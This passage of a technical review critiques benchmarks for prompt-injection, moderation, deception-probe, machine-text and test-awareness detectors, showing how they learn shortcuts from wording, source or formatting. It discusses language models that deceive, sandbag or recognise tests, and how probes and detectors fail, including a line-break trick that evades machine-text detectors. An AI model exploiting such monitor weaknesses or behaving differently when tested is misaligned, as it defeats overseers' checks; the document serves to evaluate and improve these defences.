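Here $R_b$ is the word's rank in the benign collection and $R_m$ is its rank in the malicious one, with the most frequent word ranked first. A word that ranked 5,000th in the benign collection and 50th in the malicious one would have a difference of 4,950. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. GPT-4o-mini then used the resulting list of 113 trigger words to write 339 harmless prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu checked the prompts by hand.

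They tested detectors on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. The table converts their accuracies on harmless prompts into false-positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
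| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Li and Liu report in their abstract that accuracy on NotInject falls to around 60%, close to random guessing. That figure fits only ProtectAIv2, since PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset classified less than 6% of the prompts correctly. Random guessing is also a poor reference point, because every NotInject prompt is harmless and a detector that never flags anything would score 100%.

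ProtectAIv2 flagged NotInject's trigger-word prompts about three times as often as ordinary ones, which suggests that the words affect its decisions. PromptGuard flagged nearly every NotInject prompt, but it also flagged almost three quarters of the ordinary ones, so much of its problem is indiscriminate flagging. LlamaGuard3 flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it caught fewer than a third of the attacks.

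InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, had one of the better balances between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. To find its shortcuts, they gave an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using those tokens and retrained the detector with them. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote NotInject, using the same prompt template, so some of the improvement may come from training on that model's harmless sentences.

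Later results on NotInject also depend on how readily a detector flags prompts. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested three small language models as injection detectors on 330 harmless NotInject prompts and 5,000 real attacks from an email-based competition. Gemma 3 12B caught 95.7% of the attacks but flagged 41.5% of the harmless prompts. Phi-4-mini flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts but caught only 17.4% of the attacks. When two copies of Gemma argued opposite sides and a third decided, the false-positive rate fell to 26.4%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, to 73.8%.

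Current content-safety models do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model families, and all except Granite Guardian flagged at most 4% of the prompts with three trigger words. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three, as one would expect if the words had a cumulative effect. But most of these models detect harmful content in general, and words such as "ignore" are much less characteristic of harmful content than of prompt injection, so the models' low rates don't show that specialised injection detectors have improved.

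A language model wrote NotInject's sentences to include particular words, and real users might never write them. *PIDS-Bench* added harmless, security-related prompts from public collections and found that injection detectors raised excessive false alarms on both kinds, so the problem isn't confined to artificial sentences.

### Abusive language

Researchers studying abusive language encountered these problems before chatbots were common. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so dataset builders often searched for topics likely to attract it. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found that the words most strongly associated with abuse in one widely used Twitter dataset included "commentator" and "football", because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sports broadcasting. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising the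 topic, but it would then probably flag an ordinary tweet about a football commentator.

A random sample does not remove the problem if the topic itself attracts abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and a classifier trained on these comments tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing it. To measure this bias, they filled the same toxic and non-toxic sentence templates with different identity terms, so that the term could not predict the label. They reduced the bias by adding harmless text containing the over-represented terms to the training data.

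*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to a suite of 29 tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless content. Eleven of them use harmless posts that resemble hate speech, including reclaimed slurs, negated hateful statements and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues found that several of the models they tested were too sensitive to keywords and often misclassified posts that condemned hate speech.

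In 2026 tests, Lek and colleagues found that unsafe-looking words still mislead some moderation models. They used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with wording that looks unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". They also measured average F1 on six other datasets with both safe and unsafe examples.

| Moderation model | PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |
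| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |

WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same average F1, but WildGuard flagged nearly twice as many of the harmless PHTest prompts. We therefore cannot tell from the mixed datasets how often a model will flag harmless requests of this kind. ShieldGemma flagged the fewest PHTest prompts but had by far the lowest average F1. These figures concern unsafe-looking wording in general, so we cannot tell from them whether the models have overcome the problem with identity terms.

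LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, estimates how likely the text would be under each label and chooses the label that makes the text most likely. They argue that this makes it account for the whole text rather than its most suspicious fragment. When they used the same model to predict the label directly from the text, its average F1 on the five datasets in that comparison was about 4 percentage points lower. This is evidence that the scoring method improves overall detection, but weaker evidence that it reduces false positives caused by alarming words, because PHTest was not among the five.

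Lek and colleagues also revealed XSTest prompts from left to right and tracked how the models' scores changed. Most competing models often jumped from low confidence to near certainty that a prompt was unsafe when a particular fragment appeared. Such a jump can be correct, because one phrase can make a request harmful, but it is an error if later context makes the request harmless and the score stays high.

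The topic of a prompt can also affect whether a moderation model flags the response. A model should not flag a safe response merely because the user asked for something harmful. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of flagged responses by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The share rose by 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and by less than half a point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses.

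### Deception

Deception detectors face the same difficulty, because an honest reply can occur in a conversation about lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise when a language model intends to deceive. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 on their test sets, which included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The 1% rate comes from easy negatives, so it doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest replies in conversations that involve deception. Kale and Vishwanath note that it does flag such replies.

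The training method suggests why. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built pairs of examples from simple factual statements. Both examples in a pair contain the same statement as the model's reply, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the...". They differ only in the instruction before it, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers supply the reply instead of letting the model write it. They also exclude the reply's last five tokens so that the probe cannot use the truth of the finished statement.

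The reply is the same in both halves of each of these pairs, so the label records only which instruction preceded it, not whether the model lied. A probe cannot separate the two halves by the topic or style of the reply. But only one of the two instructions mentions deception, so the probe can learn to detect that the conversation is about deception. That would explain the false alarms on honest replies.

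Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes detect the intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They found a similar pattern on Llama 3.3 70B. This is good evidence that the probes do not depend much on the subject of the facts. However, it does not show whether the probes detect the model's intent or the content of the instruction, because the experiment changes both together.

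Their results on ten test sets show how much performance depends on the type of deception. With the original instructions, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is explicitly told to lie. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model stays truthful under pressure to lie, it scored only 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A probe that responds to explicit instructions to deceive would produce this contrast, although differences in the kind of lie could also contribute.

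New instructions aimed at lying under pressure raised the score on that part of MASK to 0.697. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of these specialised probes separately for each test set, the mean AUROC was 0.797. Because they chose after seeing the test results, this figure estimates what a well-matched probe might achieve and overstates what a user could expect from choosing in advance. The best single probe, which they selected on separate validation examples, had a mean AUROC of 0.721.

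Natarajan and colleagues review earlier critiques that also found probes were detecting something broader than deception. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that probes trained to recognise true statements could fail on negated versions of their training statements. Levy (2024) found that another set of lie detectors mainly separated factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Parrack and colleagues (2025) reported that instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play. Fiction and role-play are useful negatives because they contain invented statements but no intent to mislead the user.

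They also compared monitors that read only a model's text with monitors that use both the text and a probe. This comparison measures how much the activations add to the text, which a probe's score alone cannot do. For example, when Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test set and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. This could mean that the activations represent deception clearly, or that the honest and deceptive conversations differ in some obvious way. Training a word-count classifier on the same split would help distinguish these explanations, as would using honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt.

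## Source and formatting: pooled attack datasets, machine-written text and test-awareness probes

Even when positives and negatives cover the same topics, source conventions such as line breaks, markup or opening phrases can reveal the label.

Mosscap is a collection of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. The same system prompt precedes every attempt, giving the model the password and forbidding the model to reveal it. Because every item is an attack, a detector can classify all of Mosscap correctly by recognising the system prompt, whatever the user wrote. That detector would also flag harmless questions to the same chatbot, such as one about the weather.

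Max Fomin of the security company Zenity pooled Mosscap with 17 other datasets for *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper. The pool has 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, and of the 17 that remained, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A program that saw nothing but the name of a prompt's dataset could therefore do well by guessing that dataset's commoner label. If dataset $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of the prompts, and a share $p_s$ of those are malicious, the program's accuracy is

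$$\sum_s w_s \max(p_s,\, 1-p_s)$$

With the published sizes and shares, this comes to about 90%. Using $p_s$ as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.97. Fomin's probe, a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each fifth of the prompts after training it on the other four. That result looks much less impressive compared with 0.97 than with 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

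### Leaving one dataset out

Cross-validation, like any random split, does not reveal this leak. Fomin therefore used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), which trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the held-out dataset, and repeats this for each dataset. Researchers who study transfer between domains already used this method, and the paper's contribution was to apply it to individual attack datasets.

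| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 AUROC, though the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Gemma and Qwen, Fomin chose which layer to read by its LODO accuracy, so their LODO scores are probably a little too high.

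However, some of the gap may come from how the paper calculates AUROC. A dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own, so the paper pools the scores from all the held-out datasets and calculates a single AUROC. Many of the prompt pairs being compared therefore have scores from two different classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The classifiers' scores do seem to differ in this way, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Among held-out datasets with both labels, the AUROC within each one ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

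Six datasets also have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy on each. The two accuracy columns come from different samples of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
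| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Results also varied between models in ways that cross-validation would not have predicted. When Fomin trained the probes without InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of those attacks and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

### Which features depend on the source

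Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see what the probes had learned. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A classifier trained on these features identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A classifier trained on the raw activations, which the main probe used, was correct 89.1% of the time.

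Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight depends on particular datasets. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 4 to 1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.25, and a feature whose weight changes sign has a negative retention. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 among the top 50 on Gemma. The count is sensitive to the cut-off, and on Llama it is 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

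A simpler check would have missed some of Llama's 14 shortcuts. Six of the 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, as a real sign of an attack would be, but lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was left out. One kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

But low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap accounted for six of the low-retention features, more than any other dataset. A feature that responds to Mosscap's system prompt would lose weight without Mosscap, but so would a feature that correctly recognises password requests, since almost no other dataset contains them. Deleting all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

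The paper also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
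| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap on Llama, although that gap is in AUROC and the changes are in accuracy. The conclusion still holds, because no remedy improved accuracy by even one point and several reduced it.

Removing the dataset directions was the most informative failure. It raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin infers that the activations partly mix information about the dataset with information about safety. But the benchmark would produce some overlap even if the model represented the two separately. With eleven single-label datasets, any direction that separates attacks from benign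 prompts also separates some datasets from others, so removing everything that identifies a dataset also removes some real evidence of attacks. Adjusting the activations can't make up for missing data, such as harmless messages under Mosscap's system prompt.

### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar attacks

LODO removes a dataset's attacks from training along with its conventions. If LLMail's attackers used tricks that appear nowhere else, even a detector with no shortcuts might miss them. The gap therefore may not measure the leak alone.

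Enron is the best evidence that new attacks are not the whole explanation, because it consists of ordinary office emails that contain no attacks. Leaving it out of training still raised the share of its emails that the probe flagged from 0.8% to 17.4%. Without Enron, the only email collections left in the training data are LLMail, which is all attacks, and part of BIPIA, a set of prompts, 95% of them malicious, with instructions planted in emails, code and tables. A probe trained on that mixture is likely to learn to treat the look of an email as a sign of attack.

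Fomin also left out whole categories at a time. The table compares this with leaving out single datasets.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For harmful requests, novelty clearly matters, because the probe did far better on AdvBench and HarmBench when it could train on one of them. For jailbreaks and indirect injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes), training on other datasets of the same category hardly helped. The probe's weak results there must therefore come from something narrower than an unfamiliar category, perhaps each dataset's formatting or its particular version of the attack.

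A further check used only datasets with both labels. On five of them, cross-validation and LODO accuracy differed by an average of 12.5 points, so single-label datasets are not the only source of the problem. Adding BIPIA raised the average to 41.1 points. If the averages weight datasets by size, BIPIA's gap was about 90 points, much larger than in the main experiment, where the probe classified 63% of BIPIA correctly. This is probably because Fomin also restricted the training data to mixed-label datasets, and BIPIA is the only one of these with indirect injections. In that case, most of BIPIA's gap comes from testing the probe on a type of attack that was missing from its training data.

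A cleaner test puts benign and malicious content into the same surroundings, so an unfamiliar format affects both labels equally. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests injection detectors this way. It builds matched benign and injected sets from the contexts in BIPIA and the correct tool calls in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, and directly measures their overlap with the detectors' training data.

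Developers have begun to report LODO themselves. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a commercial-style security detector on 16 public benchmarks, applies the same threshold to all of them, and includes LODO among its diagnostics. Its headline result still comes from ordinary cross-validation that splits the data by row.

### Line breaks in machine-written abstracts

In Fomin's pool, the conventions of the source are mixed with the content of the attacks. Detectors of machine-written text are a simpler case, because researchers can change a text's formatting without changing its words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific text from six published resources. Each set contains human documents and documents that a language model wrote from a title or prompt.

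They began with a surface baseline, a logistic regression on 27 features that don't depend on which words a text contains. The features include word and sentence length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals and line breaks. The baseline's macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, was between 0.833 and 0.997 in five-fold cross-validation.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the texts by replacing every line break or run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. The table shows six of the ten sets. Its last column gives the AUROC of a classifier that used only the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

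| Set | Macro-F1, 27 features | Macro-F1 after normalising | AUROC, four formatting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

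The high scores on arXiv abstracts come from formatting. The collectors kept the human abstracts' original line breaks, which were made to fit an 80-column screen, and the median line is 76 characters long. The language models returned each abstract as a single block, with a median line length of about 480 characters. Every human abstract in M4 and SemEval-2024 also contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. The rule "a text with a double space is human" is therefore 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 abstracts.

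The three arXiv sets are not independent examples of this fault, because SemEval-2024 reused data from M4, and COLING-2025 extended the SemEval data with text from newer language models. By then the double spaces no longer separated the classes, but the different processing still showed in the line breaks, which appeared in 90.6% of human abstracts and only 26.3% of machine-written ones.

GPABench2 and CHEAT have almost no formatting leak, but the 27 features still do well on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace this mainly to a difference in average word length, which normalising cannot remove. Unlike line wrapping, word length is a property of the writing itself and may be a legitimate signal.

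### Changing the format without changing the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy devised format counterfactuals to test whether a particular detector uses a formatting leak. They reformat a machine-written text to match the human texts in the same set, using the line lengths and the rates of double spaces, quotation marks and dashes they measured there. A program checks that the letters and digits are unchanged. If the detector then gives the text a lower machine score, the formatting must be responsible.

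However, some detectors are unstable and react to any edit. As a placebo, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformat the same text again, using the formatting of the machine-written texts instead. Their main measure is the average fall in the machine score under human formatting minus the average fall under the placebo. The score of the original text cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{mean score shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[s(x_{\text{machine}}) - s(x_{\text{human}})\right]$$

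where $s$ is the detector's machine score, from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{machine}}$ and $x_{\text{human}}$ are the two reformatted versions of text $x$. The sum runs over all $n$ machine-written texts in the test, which were 500 per set.

They also report how often formatting changes the detector's decision. Of the machine-written texts that the detector originally classified correctly, this is the share it labels "human" after human formatting is applied, again minus the share for the placebo. The table gives both measures for a public ChatGPT-text detector released with the HC3 dataset.

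| Set | Machine texts caught originally | Mean score shift | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 31.8% | 0.200 | 45.3% |
| M4, arXiv | 36.6% | 0.267 | 57.9% |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 44.4% | 0.207 | 42.3% |
| IDMGSP | 47.8% | −0.171 | −33.9% |
| CHEAT | 63.2% | −0.010 | −1.6% |

Re-wrapping reverses 42–58% of the detector's correct decisions. The paper's abstract gives this share as 20–27%, but 0.20 to 0.27 is the mean score shift on the arXiv sets. The detector caught fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts before re-wrapping, so the reversals amount to 14–21% of all machine-written abstracts.

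Voznyuk and Grabovoy prefer the mean score shift because the share of reversed decisions can exaggerate the effect of formatting. A weak detector is likely to catch the texts whose formatting looked most machine-like, and human formatting changes these the most.

IDMGSP is a useful control because its formatting leak is in the opposite direction. About 24% of its machine-written introductions contain line breaks, and none of the human ones do. The shift was negative on this dataset, but it should still have been positive if the test only measured the selection of machine-like texts. Machine formatting reversed 41.8% of correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for human formatting. On CHEAT, where the two classes have similar formatting, the shift was close to zero.

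The effect was also one-sided. Giving human texts machine formatting reversed at most 2% of correct decisions, so wrapped lines make the detectors more likely to classify a text as human, but unbroken text rarely makes them classify it as machine-written. A student could therefore escape detection by adding line breaks to a machine-written abstract.

Detectors differed in how much they relied on formatting. OpenAI's detector of GPT-2 text had mean score shifts of 0.12 to 0.14 on the arXiv sets. RADAR, trained against a program that paraphrases text to avoid detection, had an average shift of almost zero. Human formatting still reversed 5% to 18% of RADAR's correct decisions on the arXiv sets, net of the placebo, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy's conclusion that it does not rely on formatting at all is a little too strong.

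### Normalising the text before training

The same leak affects detectors trained on these benchmarks, but only if the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, preserves it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two language models of similar design: RoBERTa, whose tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, and DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them. On the three arXiv sets, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997. DeBERTa had only 0.687 to 0.773, about the same as the 27-feature baseline after normalising. On a leaderboard, RoBERTa would look like a much better detector.

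After training on raw arXiv abstracts, however, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of the four benchmarks without this formatting pattern, which is the score for giving every text the same label when the classes are balanced. Apparently the model had learned to rely on line breaks and could not tell the classes apart without them.

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the abstracts before training, the average on those four benchmarks rose to 0.652. That is a large improvement, though random guessing would give about 0.5. Normalising made little difference on sets without a formatting leak, so the gain seems to come from removing the leak rather than from simplifying the text in general.

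The overall figures are less striking. Across all ten sets, normalising reduced the gap between RoBERTa's scores on its own benchmark and on the others from 0.320 to 0.216. About 70% of this reduction came from a 0.074 fall in the score on its own benchmark, while the score on the others rose by only 0.030.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the raw text and giving less weight to training examples that the 27-feature baseline classified confidently. The baseline classified the SemEval-2024 abstracts so confidently that almost all of them lost nearly all their weight, and the detector predicted a single label. Reweighting needs examples on which the shortcut fails, and this benchmark has hardly any. Fomin's reweighting experiments had a related problem, because changing the weight of a dataset with only one label doesn't add examples of the other label.

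The evidence here covers English scientific text and a few kinds of formatting. But the fault comes from a common way of building benchmarks, which takes one class from the web and the other from a model's API. A team can prevent it by processing both classes the same way before release.

### Probes for test awareness

Formatting is harder to separate from the target property when it concerns a text's purpose. Evaluation awareness, or test awareness, is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers have looked for this ability by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages to chatbots.

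Benchmark questions also tend to follow rigid templates, such as a question with four lettered options, while users write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate a prompt's purpose from its format by collecting prompts with all four combinations of the two.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
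| Free-form | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

To make the rewritten prompts, she sorted the user messages by the kind of reasoning they required and had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, turn the suitable ones into benchmark questions without mentioning a test. She also selected user messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, because typical messages were less than half as long. That left 1,076 prompts in each of the two groups.

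Devbunova first trained logistic probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, using only ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. She then trained a second set on all four combinations of label and format, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes at one layer classified as "evaluation". Other layers gave similar results.

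| Training data | Benchmark questions | Free-form evaluation | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

If the four groups count equally, the usual probe is right about 51% of the time, while a rule that called everything in benchmark format a test would score 50%. The template seems to matter much more than tone, because almost no user messages were labelled as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal academic style without a template.

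The construction of negatives can easily distort such a test. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts, it filled in the "Answer:" field in some of them. The probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the format's effect.

The labels are open to dispute. Once a user's message has become a question with four lettered options, most readers would probably call it a test question too. It counts as ordinary use only because of its origin, which the text no longer shows. Similarly, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue does not ask anyone to solve anything, so labelling it "ordinary use" is hardly a mistake. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. These problems weaken the claim that the usual probe is wrong about particular prompts, but the probe still clearly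 depends on the template.

They matter more for the improvement to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. Training on all four combinations did remove the format shortcut, but each of the four groups still came from its own source, and she tested the probe on a random 20% of the same data. A probe that only recognised the sources, with MuTual and the three benchmarks on one side and ShareGPT and its DeepSeek rewrites on the other, would have done just as well.

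Devbunova's results on unseen sources support the same conclusion. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. If these prompts are labeled by origin, as in the rest of the study, the probe trained on all four combinations missed every test question from a new source. Devbunova therefore warns against using such probes as general safety monitors. Her study covers only one model and linear probes, and she does not claim that models lack test awareness.

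### How the probes depend on their prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) didn't use a probe but asked language models directly whether each prompt in Devbunova's four groups came from an evaluation. On an earlier set of chat transcripts, Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.644. On the four groups, these fell to 0.508 and 0.491, and the best model reached only 0.622. Gemma and Llama classed most benchmark questions as tests, but they also classed nearly all the rewritten user messages as tests. The models' answers therefore depended on format much as the usual probe's did, although the doubtful labels also affect this result.

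Nayan and colleagues also present evidence that a probe can keep working when the prompt format changes. They used the "stages oversight" dataset of 400 prompts, half from testing and half from deployment. When they rewrote the prompts, Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a logistic probe trained on the original versions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewriting disrupts the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact.

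However, the rewriting was a weak test of the probe. The rewritten versions tried on it added a fixed passage before or after each prompt, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested. Adding the same passage to both classes preserves every existing difference between them, so a probe that relied on format would still tell them apart.

Those existing differences are large. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same 400 prompts and obtained an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" indicate the label. Many studies of test awareness evaluate their probes on this set.

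Noël's main experiment concerned a different kind of probe, built from a few contrasting prompts rather than trained on the test data. Researchers average a model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, do the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new text by how far the model's activations on that text lie along this direction.

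Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text, so both prompts in a pair had the same topic and task format. But the wording still determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With the same announcement, changing only the wording for ordinary use shifted the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

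Correlations over four models are usually mostly noise, but Noël found that each pair of wordings showed a similar trend on separate halves of the test items. Two further families of models also gave both positive and negative correlations. For the original four, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores, so adding test items would do little to make the comparison reliable. More wordings would help, and Noël estimates that about nine are needed even under favourable assumptions.

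He also tested meaningless directions, which he made by choosing at random which half of each contrasting pair released by an earlier study to treat as the evaluation. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores published for the real ones. The usual score is the AUROC's largest distance above or below 0.5 at any layer, and with dozens of layers, some layer will separate the classes by chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the published score corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format.

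Noël leaves open the possibility that models are aware of tests. In one published study of 15 models, awareness grew with model size, and the correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for the choice of layer. He lacked the material to apply the stricter check, which uses meaningless directions, to that study.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair sharing a task and matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does rule out differences in topic or length between the two halves. But one half of a pair may refer explicitly to a benchmark or test, so the probe could respond to talk of testing, just as the deception probes could respond to talk of deceiving. The paper evaluates the probe on WildChat, which consists of real conversations,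 and on three benchmarks. If the probe separates WildChat from the benchmarks, it could be doing so by format.

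## Properties that depend on more than one item, and baselines that see only one

The detectors discussed so far each judge a single text, but some target properties depend on more than one item. Whether a passage contradicts a claim depends on both the passage and the claim. Whether a text was in a model's training data depends on the text and the model, and whether several messages form one plan depends on all of the messages.

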